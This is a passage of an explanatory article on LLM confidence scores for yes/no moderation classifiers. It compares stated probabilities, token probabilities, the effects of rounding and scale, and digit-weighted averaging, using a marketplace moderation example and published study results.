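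They then used the accuracy probe to correct the stated confidence. For each question, they read the expected accuracy from the activations and added a vector that pushed the stated number towards it. On mathematics problems, this reduced ECE from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points for Mistral-7B, from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Users of a text-only service can't apply this method.

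The perpendicular directions are limited evidence for two reasons. Two probes with perpendicular directions can still produce correlated numbers, because the activations tend to vary together from one question to the next. The prompts also differ from those of a typical classifier. One asked for a confidence without any answer and another asked for the confidence before the solution, so neither shows what happens when the label comes first.

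Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found a similar gap when the model answered before stating its confidence. Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance. A probe on the model's activations reached 0.805 on the same questions.

Cacioli also tried to close the gap by training the model to state how often it had been right in ten attempts. The planned version failed because it left out the questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence. With those questions included, AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model almost always stated 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

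### Why the number can still rank cases well

Sun and colleagues converted stated confidence to a class probability and measured how well it ranked positives above negatives, using nine models and three yes/no datasets. The normalized area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.80 over 25 combinations of model and dataset, and ranged from 0.41 to 0.95. Counting GPT-5-nano's three constant scores as 0 instead of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.74, still far better than chance.

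This does not contradict the evidence for a gap, because a class probability also reflects the predicted label. Suppose a model labels 90% of violations and 90% of innocent messages correctly, and always states 95% confidence. After conversion, every "yes" scores 0.95 and every "no" scores 0.05. A random violation outscores a random innocent message in 81% of pairs and ties with it in 18%, so AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. All of this ranking quality comes from the labels, because the stated confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and so has an AUROC of 0.5 for telling them apart.

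A marketplace can therefore get a useful review queue from an accurate model even if its stated confidence is unreliable. Accepting labels without review is riskier, because the small models in these studies were bad at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking about "yes" and "no" separately

An operator can check stated probabilities without labelled data by asking the model, in separate calls, how likely it is that a message breaks the rule and how likely it is that the message does not. The two numbers should sum to 1. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) calls this property complementarity and derives it from the axioms of probability. The calls must be separate because a model that writes both numbers in one reply can get the second by subtracting the first from 1.

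*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) applied this test to Qwen3.8-27B, using 160 items with three possible labels each. For example, a text might support a statement, contradict it or do neither. For each label, the model was asked for the probability that the label applied and, separately, the probability that it did not, which gave 480 pairs. The sum of each pair differed from 1 by 0.122 on average.

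In 88% of pairs, the two probabilities added up to within 0.1 of 1. But in 47 pairs the model gave both statements more than 50%, and in 10 it gave both less than 50%. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would reach opposite decisions on these cases depending on whether the prompt asked if the label applied or if it did not. The problem varies between models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this test almost perfectly. Their own experiment used only one wording for each question, so part of the inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording in general.

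Passing the test does not make a score useful, since a model that answers 50% to every question always passes. More complicated tests can catch this case. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) combines separate judgments about two events, A and B, into sums that should equal zero. One such identity is

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

A model that always answers 50% scores 0.5 on this test. But no test of this kind can show that the probabilities are right, because a model can be consistently wrong.

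### Dividing by the alternatives

Inconsistency between scores can also help correct them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, start from the idea that when a model has little information about a subject, mentioning a claim in the prompt raises its confidence in that claim. In their example, a model that knows nothing about an actor might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate call, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. Since he can't have been born in both years, the two scores should total at most 100%, and the excess suggests that neither is reliable.

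Their method, DINCO, has the model generate alternatives to its answer, which they call distractors, and asks for the confidence in each one separately. If p₀ is the confidence in the original answer and p₁, p₂ and so on are the confidences in the distractors, the normalized confidence is

p₀ / max(1, p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …).

The weights w come from a separate language model that compares the claims. They reduce the influence of distractors that repeat each other or don't contradict the original answer. If the total is below 1, the confidence doesn't change, because the list may have missed the right answer. In the example, each birth year drops from 60% to 50%. The full method then averages this result with a sampled frequency. It uses ten calls in total for the distractors and the repeated answers.

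The normalization assumes that mentioning a claim inflates the confidence in every alternative by about the same factor. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this only indirectly, by checking one of its consequences. On 1,000 trivia questions, Qwen3-8B's total confidence across all the candidate answers was higher, on average, when its own answer was wrong.

Most of their tests measured confidence as the token probability of "Yes" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct, rather than as a written number. With this score, normalization alone reduced ECE for Qwen3-8B on trivia from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. The full method reached an ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.879.

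On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the text-only version, which uses written numbers, gave mixed results compared with the prompt that asks for several guesses with probabilities in one reply.

| Model | Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Several guesses in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| GPT-4.1 | Normalization alone | 0.213 | 0.607 |
| GPT-4.1 | Full DINCO | 0.161 | 0.605 |
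| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Several guesses in one reply | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Normalization alone | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Full DINCO | 0.079 | 0.697 |

Calibration improved greatly for both models, but ranking improved only for Gemini. Sampled frequency alone, with an AUROC of about 0.75, ranked answers better than text-only DINCO for both models.

A yes/no classifier is simpler because the only alternative to "breaks the rule" is "does not break the rule". These two claims always contradict each other and the model needs no distractors, so two calls are enough. Suppose two messages both get 80% for breaking the rule, but the opposite claim gets 20% for the first message and 50% for the second. Dividing by the total leaves the first at 0.80 and lowers the second to 0.8/1.3 = 0.62. Recalibration could not have separated them. Because the two labels cover every case,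 the operator can also divide when the total is below 1. However, Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested their method on factual questions and biographies, so it is still unknown whether this improves the ranking of a yes/no classifier.

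## Why stated probabilities fall on a few round numbers

The probabilities in the last example, 80%, 50% and 20%, are round numbers, and real models mostly give round numbers too. Xiong and colleagues noticed in 2023 that models usually state their confidence in multiples of five. Researchers have since measured how few distinct values models use, looked for the cause and tried to get models to use more.

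### How few values models use

Beyazit and colleagues asked three models for class probabilities on about 42,000 cases from 11 yes/no datasets, covering subjects from film reviews to heart disease. Claude 3 Sonnet used 16 distinct values, an open Qwen model used 21 and Amazon's Nova Pro used 23. When the researchers had the Qwen model answer only yes or no and read the token probabilities of its answers, they got 41,671 distinct values, nearly one per case.

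Beyazit and colleagues examined the stated numbers character by character. The first decimal could be any digit, with the extremes slightly more common, but the second was usually 0 or 5. Ten first decimals and two second decimals give 20 values, and 1.00 makes 21, about as many as the models used. Beyazit and colleagues call this tendency to round "rounding bias".

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. Six models answered about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its confidence scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a score of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

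### The effective number of levels

Because a count of distinct values can mislead, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, report the effective number of levels instead. In its simplest form,

effective number of levels = 1 / sum over values of (share of cases with that value)².

The sum in this formula is the chance that two random cases have the same score. If a model uses four values equally often, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and the effective number is 4. Suppose the marketplace's model gives a score of 95 to 50% of the messages, 90 to 30%, 10 to 10% and 5 to 10%. The sum is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36, so the effective number is 2.8. If the model replaced the 5s with ten different values, each for 1% of the messages, the count of distinct values would rise from 4 to 13. The effective number would still be about 2.8, because two random messages would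 tie almost as often as before.

Gondara and colleagues had three LLMs each grade the quality of the same 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 37 values, but four of them (85, 75, 65 and 45) made up 70% of its grades. Two random answers had a 14.3% chance of getting the same grade, which is the chance they would have if the model used 1/0.143 = 7.0 grades equally often. This effective number of levels was 8.2 and 9.9 for the other two models. On a scale from 1 to 5, it was between 3.3 and 4.2. The longer scale therefore gave only about two to three times as many effective levels, although it offers about twenty times as many values.

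The effective number also depends less on dataset size than the count of distinct values does. In random thirds of the data, DeepSeek's count fell from 37 to an average of 28, while its effective number remained 7.0. Counts from studies of different sizes are therefore hard to compare.

The shares that Dai and Wang report set an upper limit on the effective number for each of their models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 100 made up 68.4% of the answers and the next two values together made up 23.7%. The sum of squares would be smallest if those two values were equally common, so it is at least 0.684² + 2 × 0.1185² = 0.496, and the effective number is at most 2.0.

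| Model | Most common value | Top three values together | Distinct values | Effective levels, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 4.6 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 2.0 |

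These limits are lower than the effective numbers in the grading experiment, probably because the models were confident about most questions, while the quality of the chatbot answers varied more. The yes/no classifiers that Sun and colleagues tested also produced few distinct values of q, the confidence in the thresholded prediction. The median number was six, and in the median case 58% of the examples shared one value, so the effective number was at most 1/0.58² = 3.0.

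### Where the round numbers come from

One explanation is that round numbers are common in the text models learn from. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in Dolma, an open collection of training text, compared with about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

A rough calculation suggests that frequency does not explain the whole effect. Suppose every multiple of five is five times as common as each of the four whole numbers that follow it. A model that reproduced these frequencies would put 5/9, or 56%, of its probability on multiples of five. Dai and Wang read the token probabilities of two open models at the point where each model states its confidence. Among the five most likely tokens, multiples of five accounted for 92% of the probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94%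 in Qwen3-235B. But the counts in Dolma include discounts, statistics and every other use of a percentage, so they may not reflect how people write about their own confidence.

Beyazit and colleagues suggest that models imitate human rounding. People prefer round numbers when they express quantities, and models learn from what people write. People presumably round more when they estimate a probability than when they quote a statistic, which would explain why models give round numbers even more often than you would expect from how common those numbers are in text overall. This explanation overlaps with the first, since human rounding is one reason round numbers are common in text.

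Dai and Wang tried to reduce this rounding by using unusual scales, such as 0 to 73 or 14 to 86. The share of answers that were multiples of five fell from 89–97% to 69–83%, still far above the 20% or so expected if every whole number were equally likely. On a scale from 3 to 38, the share was still 58–68%, and 9–21% of the answers were well outside the permitted range. Dai and Wang attribute the rounding to how often number tokens appear in training text. But a person asked for a number between 0 and 73 might also choose 50 or 70, so human rounding would explain these results equally well. Separating the two explanations would probably require training models on text with different number frequencies, which neither study did.

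A third possibility is that the stated numbers are coarse because the model's belief is itself coarse. The 41,671 distinct token probabilities are only weak evidence against this, because tiny differences between them may carry no information. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) provides better evidence from a test in which a model faced situations that should have made it uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it stated its confidence in words, but in 80% when it had to give a number, with most of the probability on the token "5", which meant "certain". The model could evidently distinguish many of these situations from certain ones, but its numbers did not show the difference. The probes described earlier predicted accuracy from activations better than the stated confidence did, which also suggests that models have more information than their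 stated confidence conveys.

Models also favour a few values on scales with hardly any round numbers. Licht and colleagues had models rate political texts from 1 to 9, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. The digit-weighted score, which averages the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, generally agreed better with human judgements than the printed rating did, so the probabilities of the other digits still held some information. The larger of two Llama models put more of its probability on a single digit, so averaging changed its scores less.

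The digit probabilities therefore show that the preference for certain numbers exists before the software picks a token. Sampling at a higher temperature removes little of it. For GPT-5.2 on the general knowledge questions, going from temperature 0 to 1 reduced the share of multiples of five only from 94% to 88%. But the digit probabilities don't show where the model learned this preference, or whether it forms a precise probability and then rounds it.

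### Asking for finer numbers

One possible remedy is to ask for more precise numbers. Beyazit and colleagues tried six such prompts with Claude 3 Sonnet. The table shows the results pooled across all 11 datasets. Granularity in recall is the cell width defined earlier, and lower is better.

| Request | Distinct values | Granularity in recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: probability from 0 to 1 | 15 | 0.444 | 0.77 |
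| Number from 0 to 100 | 15 | 0.409 | 0.76 |
| Do not default to multiples of 0.05 | 34 | 0.344 | 0.79 |
| Two decimal places | 41 | 0.216 | 0.74 |
| Rough value, then a fine value within 0.03 of it | 45 | 0.194 | 0.80 |
| List of varied example values in the prompt | 24 | 0.413 | 0.79 |
| Twenty values in one reply, one picked at random | 103 | 0.075 | 0.75 |

Asking for a rough value and then a fine one looked best on the pooled data because it improved both resolution and ranking. That improvement may come from making scores more comparable between datasets, which would not help a marketplace with a single rule. When the researchers evaluated each dataset separately and averaged the results, this prompt raised the number of distinct values only from 10 to 21, and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79. Picking one of twenty values gave the best resolution but lowered the average AUROC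 on separate datasets from 0.80 to 0.76. If the operator only wants more distinct values, adding a small amount of noise to the standard score takes less compute and produces thousands.

Another approach is to have the model calculate its score. Beyazit and colleagues tested this on the Qwen model with three increasingly specific prompts. In the first, they asked the model to choose relevant features of the case and a formula for combining them. In the second, they also asked for a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, with many decimals. The third added a weight for each feature and a written calculation.

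| Prompt | Distinct values | Granularity in recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low specificity | 28 | 0.188 | 0.79 |
| Medium specificity | 89 | 0.117 | 0.75 |
| High specificity | 179 | 0.050 | 0.66 |

The extra values come at least partly from arithmetic. Suppose the model gives a marketplace message 0.9 for mentioning payment, 0.6 for suggesting another channel and 0.3 for urgency, with weights of 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The score is

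0.5 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.705.

The third decimal comes from multiplying inputs that are all multiples of 0.05, so it does not show that the model judged the message more precisely. The model can also choose different features, weights and formulas for the next message, which makes the two scores hard to compare. Beyazit and colleagues tried prescribing the type of formula. A weighted sum gave 120 distinct values and an AUROC of 0.68, and passing the sum through a logistic function gave 128 values and an AUROC of 0.69. Both ranked cases slightly better than the most specific prompt but much worse than the least specific one. The model still chose its own features and weights, so these tests do not show how well a fixed formula would work.

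When Sun and colleagues asked for confidences with three decimals, the area under the precision-recall curve fell in all six combinations of model and dataset they tested. For Llama-3.1-70B on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 0.968 to 0.822. For GPT-4o-mini on the biomedical questions in PubMedQA, it fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

Part of this decline may come from how the area appears to be calculated, which inflates the result when many cases share the same score. More distinct values would reduce that inflation even if the ranking stayed the same. But this can't explain the result on PubMedQA, where 62% of the cases are positive. A random ranking would score about 0.62, so the three-decimal scores ranked cases slightly worse than chance.

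Sun and colleagues conclude that the extra digits are noise. Small random digits could break ties between messages that would all score 0.85, which on average leaves AUROC unchanged, but they could not push a message scored 0.85 below one scored 0.60. The large decline on PubMedQA therefore suggests that asking for more digits also changed the labels or the leading digits of the confidence, so an operator who does this should check the ranking again on labelled cases.

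Less rounding does not necessarily mean better judgement either. In the grading experiment by Gondara and colleagues, 75% of Nemotron's grades on the scale from 0 to 100 were multiples of five, compared with 96% of Qwen's and nearly 100% of DeepSeek's. Yet Nemotron's grades agreed least with the reference grades from GPT-4. Nemotron may simply be a weaker judge, but its results show that varied scores are not evidence of precision.

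### A shorter scale

Dai and Wang found that a shorter scale worked better. They compared scales running from 0 to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Their main metric, metacognitive efficiency, measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its performance on the questions. A value of 1 means the confidence captures all the available information.

The 0–20 scale worked best for all seven models compared, the original six and one smaller model. Its average efficiency was 0.82, against 0.76 for the 0–100 scale and 0.70 for the 0–5 scale. The gain over the standard 0–100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. Calibration also improved. For GPT-5.2, ECE fell from 0.08 to 0.05.

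The shorter scale loses little resolution in practice, because its 21 values correspond to the multiples of five between 0 and 100, which models already tend to give. A model that would have written 95 can write 19. However, a marketplace that wants to block messages above 0.98 can't set that threshold on the shorter scale, because the nearest values are 0.95 and 1.

Some of the difference between scales may also come from the threshold used in the metric. To calculate efficiency, Dai and Wang divide answers into high and low confidence at a fixed threshold of 0.9 or 0.95. On the scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 lies above 0.9, while on the scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 do. The metric is meant to be independent of how readily a model states high confidence, but this relies on assumptions about the shape of the confidence distribution. Reporting AUROC for each scale would avoid this problem,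 but Dai and Wang report it only for the standard scale. The shorter scale is worth testing, though the evidence that it helps separate right answers from wrong ones is stronger than the evidence that it helps rank violations above innocent messages.

### The same judgement on another scale

A new scale can also change the score after the operator converts it back to the range from 0 to 1. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on many scales while the rest of the prompt stayed the same. They normalized each score with

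normalized score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).

On a scale from 0 to 5, the model gave the maximum score in 79% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it most often gave 7.0, in 58% of cases. That score normalizes to (7.0 − 6.2)/(7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8, so an answer that would have received full marks on the first scale could lose a fifth of its score. Averaged over six sets of tasks, 81.5% of scores on the scale from 6.2 to 7.2 differed by more than 0.1 from those on a scale from 0 to 100.

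Whether an unusual maximum causes this problem depends on how close a familiar number is to it. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often wrote 2.0, which becomes 0.95 after normalization, and only 12% of scores differed by more than 0.1.

Kim and colleagues reduced the problem by telling the model to give the maximum score to any fully correct or excellent answer. Without this instruction, 65% of scores for mathematics problems on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale differed by more than 0.1 from those on the 0 to 5 scale. With it, 3% did. For open-ended questions, the share fell only from 97% to 72%. Listing the permitted scores helped less in both cases. The instruction presumably works better for mathematics because it is easier to tell when a mathematics answer deserves full marks.

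Scores also differ between ordinary scales, which operators are more likely to use than one from 6.2 to 7.2. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) tested 16 scales with five models, which rated the political leaning, sentiment or toxicity of texts. The scales differed in their number of points and in whether they allowed decimals or included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved the normalized score by about 0.1 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third of the range, for example "moderately toxic" instead of "not toxic".

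Some of this movement is unavoidable, because a three-point scale has no value between 0.5 and 1. But scores also moved by 0.078 on average when the researchers switched between decimals and whole numbers on 21-point scales. Rounding on these scales can move a normalized score by at most 0.025, so the model must often have given a different rating.

Toxicity rating, the task closest to content moderation, was the most sensitive. Depending on which feature changed, 29% to 40% of comments moved to a different third. Negative numbers had the largest effect. On a scale from −10 to 10, the models appeared to use 0 for comments that were not toxic, although the prompt defined −10 as not toxic. A score of 0 becomes 0.5 after normalization, so even mildly toxic comments could end up in the highest third. Jo and colleagues recommend a scale without negative numbers for qualities that range from absent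 to strong.

Giving the models detailed rating criteria made almost no difference to how much their scores depended on the scale. An operator who changes the scale should therefore choose the threshold again using labelled cases, even if the rule and the model stay the same.

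## Token probabilities: reading the score instead of asking for it

Rounding and unfamiliar scales are problems only because the model has to write a number. If the provider returns log-probabilities, the marketplace can instead ask for "yes" or "no" and calculate the score from the probabilities of those two words. Each message then needs only one short call, and almost every message gets a different score. However, these scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, and the wording of the prompt can change how well they rank answers. Many of the strongest commercial models also don't return log-probabilities.

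### Calculating the score

The label-token score is the total probability of all spellings of "yes", divided by the total for all spellings of "yes" and "no". To get this score, the marketplace ends the prompt with "Answer only Yes or No", limits the reply to one token and requests as many alternative tokens as the provider allows. The two labels must begin with different tokens. If a label is missing from the returned tokens, the marketplace can still calculate an upper bound on its probability.

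Suppose the message is "Pay by bank transfer and I'll take 10% off", and the provider returns only the five most likely tokens.

| Token | Log-probability | Probability | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −0.039 | 0.962 | yes |
| "yes" | −3.863 | 0.021 | yes |
| Two asterisks, which open bold text | −5.116 | 0.006 | neither |
| "YES" | −5.521 | 0.004 | yes |
| "Yes" after a space | −5.809 | 0.003 | yes |

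The variants of "yes" add up to 0.990, but "no" is not in the list. The five listed tokens add up to 0.996, which leaves 0.004 for all other tokens, including every spelling of "no". The score is therefore between 0.990/(0.990 + 0.004) = 0.996 and 1. This range is enough to block the message at a threshold of 0.98, but not to rank it against other messages where "no" is also missing from the list.

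With 20 tokens, the list might also include "No" at 0.0009, and the score would be 0.990/0.9909 = 0.9991. If "no" were still missing, the marketplace could assign all the unlisted probability to that token. Assigning it zero would tie every such message at exactly 1. Anyone who runs the model themselves avoids this problem because they can read the probability of any token.

Dividing by the two labels' total can hide a badly worded prompt. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.01, while most of the rest is on "Based", as the start of "Based on the rule…". The score for "yes" is 0.67, but the model had only a 3% chance of giving either label at that point. The marketplace should therefore also record the two labels' total, and change the prompt if the total is often low.

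It also helps to store the score's logit, ln P(yes) − ln P(no), because scores very close to 1 can look identical once rounded.

### P(True) and the effect of human feedback

For open questions, the probability of the answer itself is harder to use, because it is split among the many ways the model can word the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) addresses this by having the model answer a question, then showing it the question with its proposed answer and asking whether the answer is true or false. The probability of the option "True", called P(True), gives a score for an answer of any length from a single token.

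This second call is mostly unnecessary for a yes/no classifier, because asking whether a message breaks the rule amounts to asking whether the claim "this message breaks the rule" is true. The label-token score is therefore already a form of P(True).

Kadavath and colleagues found that large pretrained models, which had learned only to continue text, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when they answered with a letter. A model tuned on human feedback looked overconfident by comparison, but dividing all its logits by 2.5 removed most of the difference. This suggests that tuning had mainly made the scores more extreme and left their order largely intact.

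OpenAI reported a similar effect in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 before this kind of training and 0.074 after it. Results like these were partly why Tian and colleagues tried stated numbers instead. These results come from models of 2022 and 2023, and companies have changed their training methods since, so the results are a poor guide to how large the effect is in current models.

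### Most scores are above 0.99

Sun and colleagues calculated label-token scores for Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini on their three yes/no datasets. The confidence in the thresholded prediction, q, was above 0.99 in 65% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. But when the same models were prompted for verbalized confidence, only 83% to 93% of their labels were correct.

This crowding, or saturation, also reduces resolution. After rounding to four decimals, the token scores had 24 to 91 distinct values of q in test sets of about 300 cases, far more than the 2 to 13 in the same models' stated confidence. Saturation matters more if the software offers only fixed thresholds. With 200 thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, only about three are at 0.99 or above, so most cases pass or fail together. Temperature scaling helps by spreading the scores over more thresholds.

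The token scores also ranked the positives in these datasets slightly better than stated confidence did, with an area under the precision-recall curve that was 0.003 to 0.050 higher. The real gain is probably larger, because straight-line interpolation overestimates the area when many scores are tied, as they are with stated confidence.

### The same answer after different text

A token probability depends on all the text before it, so the same answer can have a high probability after one prompt and a low one after a different prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, measured the size of this effect in five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested each model on four sets of questions, covering trivia, science, common misconceptions and academic subjects. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 questions.

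Each model answered every question once and stated the probability that its answer was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the grade fixed, but placed the answer after different texts and read the probabilities of its tokens each time. Because an answer could have several tokens, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities so that longer answers would not score lower merely because of their length.

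The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout.

| Text before the answer | AUROC of the token score |
|---|---|
| The question, followed by "Answer:" in the user's message | 0.568 |
| The question alone, with "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, with "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.721 |
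| The original request for a guess and a probability, with "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.757 |

The token score ranked answers much worse than the stated confidence did when it was computed after the bare question, but better when it was computed after the prompt that had produced the answers. Its AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, and since rescaling cannot change AUROC, the context must have changed the order of the answers. The better of the two scores changed in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the 95% intervals supported a clear winner in both contexts. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters and was weaker in models without instruction tuning.

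Most of the improvement came with the instruction to give a short guess, probably because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence. The probability that its reply starts directly with the answer then depends on its usual phrasing as well as its confidence in the answer. Phrasing matters less when the prompt asks for a short answer.

The context also changed calibration. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Scores after the bare question were below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations, while scores after the original prompt were above it in all 20. Which context gave the lower ECE therefore depended on the model's accuracy. The original prompt was better in 8 of the 10 combinations with accuracy above 50% and in none of those below 50%.

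The grading rule could also change how token scores compared with stated confidence. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, average accuracy fell by 0.106 on the three datasets they used for this test. After the bare question, most token scores had been too low and all the stated confidences too high on average, so the drop brought accuracy closer to the token score and further from the stated confidence. The difference between their ECEs changed by 0.181, although neither score had changed. After the original prompt, both scores were already too high, and the difference changed by only 0.005.

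These results weaken any general claim that token probabilities are better or worse than stated confidence. Studies have reached both conclusions. Tian and colleagues found that stated numbers were better calibrated, while Kim and Kang report that a 2024 study by Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better on less common questions. Researchers have read token probabilities after different prompts, and some don't report which text came before the answer. Two studies could therefore disagree even if they used the same model, questions and answers.

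In practice, though, an operator usually reads the probability in the prompt that produced the answer, and the token score did best there. The two prompts that asked for a short guess also gave similar results, with no clear change of winner between them. When the models saw a list of options and answered with a letter, the context changed the AUROC difference by only 0.043 on average and never changed the winner. A yes/no classifier is most like this last case. Its labels are also single tokens, so the operator doesn't have to choose how to combine the probabilities of several tokens. Calibration was less stable, even with letter answers. The context changed the ECE difference by at most 0.057 for four of the models, but for Qwen3.5-9B it changed it by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

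A marketplace should therefore choose its threshold again if it rewords its prompt or uses one model to check another's answers. When the same model had answered a question under two prompts and both answers were scored under the original prompt, the answer written under that prompt had a token score 0.187 higher than the other. When both were scored after the bare question, the difference was only 0.008. Part of a high token score can thus come from scoring an answer under the prompt that produced it.

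Stated confidence was no better for checking supplied answers. Kim and Kang gave the models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. The models rated a correct answer just 0.056 higher than another model's wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same probability in 46% of pairs and rated the wrong answer higher in 22%. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, they rated the standard form of the answer 0.114 higher than the first listed alternative. On questions they had got wrong, they also rated their own wrong answer slightly higher than another model's, without being told whose it was.

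### Averaging the digits of a stated number

Log-probabilities are also useful when the model does state a number. If it writes "95", the provider can return the probabilities of the other digits it might have written in each place. Merdjanovska and colleagues use them to replace the printed number with an average:

digit-weighted score = sum over d of 10d × P(tens digit = d) + sum over d of d × P(units digit = d),

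where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with a probability of 0.7 and 8 with a probability of 0.3, and the units digit is 5 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 with a probability of 0.2. The model will most likely print 95, but the score is

(90 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.3) + (5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2) = 87 + 4 = 91.

The calculation needs no extra call. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-32B on four tasks, including classifying film reviews by sentiment and products by relevance to a search. The stated confidence had 8 to 12 distinct values per dataset, while the digit-weighted score had 630 to 2,227. The five most common values of each covered 92% of the stated confidences and 1% of the digit-weighted scores.

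Ranking improved less than resolution. The AUROC for telling right labels from wrong ones rose from 0.661 to 0.670, and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The larger gain in the second measure is expected, because the researchers used stepwise interpolation, which penalizes large ties. ECE hardly changed, from 0.235 to 0.234, because averaging overconfident scores still gives an overconfident score.

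On one set of film reviews, an operator who wanted at least 98% accuracy had to reject 39.7% of answers using the stated confidence, but only 28.1% using the digit-weighted score. This example overstates the advantage of digit weighting, because the target is just above an accuracy level that the stated confidence could reach, 97.9%, by rejecting only 23.6% of answers. The digit-weighted score lets an operator meet a precise target without overshooting it, but in this case the stated confidence worked just as well for anyone who could accept accuracy a tenth of a percentage point lower.

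The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they are not. The provider returns the units probabilities that follow the tens digit the model actually wrote. In the example, they describe what comes after 9, and the model might prefer different units after 8. If it always wrote 80, the exact average would be

0.7 × (90 + 4) + 0.3 × 80 = 89.8,

and if it always wrote 89, the average would be 92.5. The error is therefore at most 1.5 points here. In general it is less than nine points times the probability of the tens digits that the model did not write, so it is small when one tens digit dominates. Calculating the exact value would take another run for each possible tens digit.

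The number 100 causes a larger problem, because a first digit of 1 could begin 10 or 100 and the formula counts it as 10. An operator can avoid this by asking for a number from 0 to 99 and having the model always write two digits. Some models store numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. For these, the operator can average the whole numbers without assuming independence, but the provider's limit on returned tokens may leave out some numbers.

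### The average beats the most likely grade

The same idea helps LLM judges, which grade or compare the outputs of other models. A judge asked for a grade from 1 to 9 normally returns the most likely one, the mode. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode with the probability-weighted mean of all nine grades. They tested GPT-4o and three smaller open models on pairs of answers for which people had chosen the better one. A judge earned one point for agreeing with the human choice and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

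The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench, one of the two test sets, when the judge graded each answer separately and without reasoning first.

| Judge | Mode | Mean rounded to a whole grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.3 |

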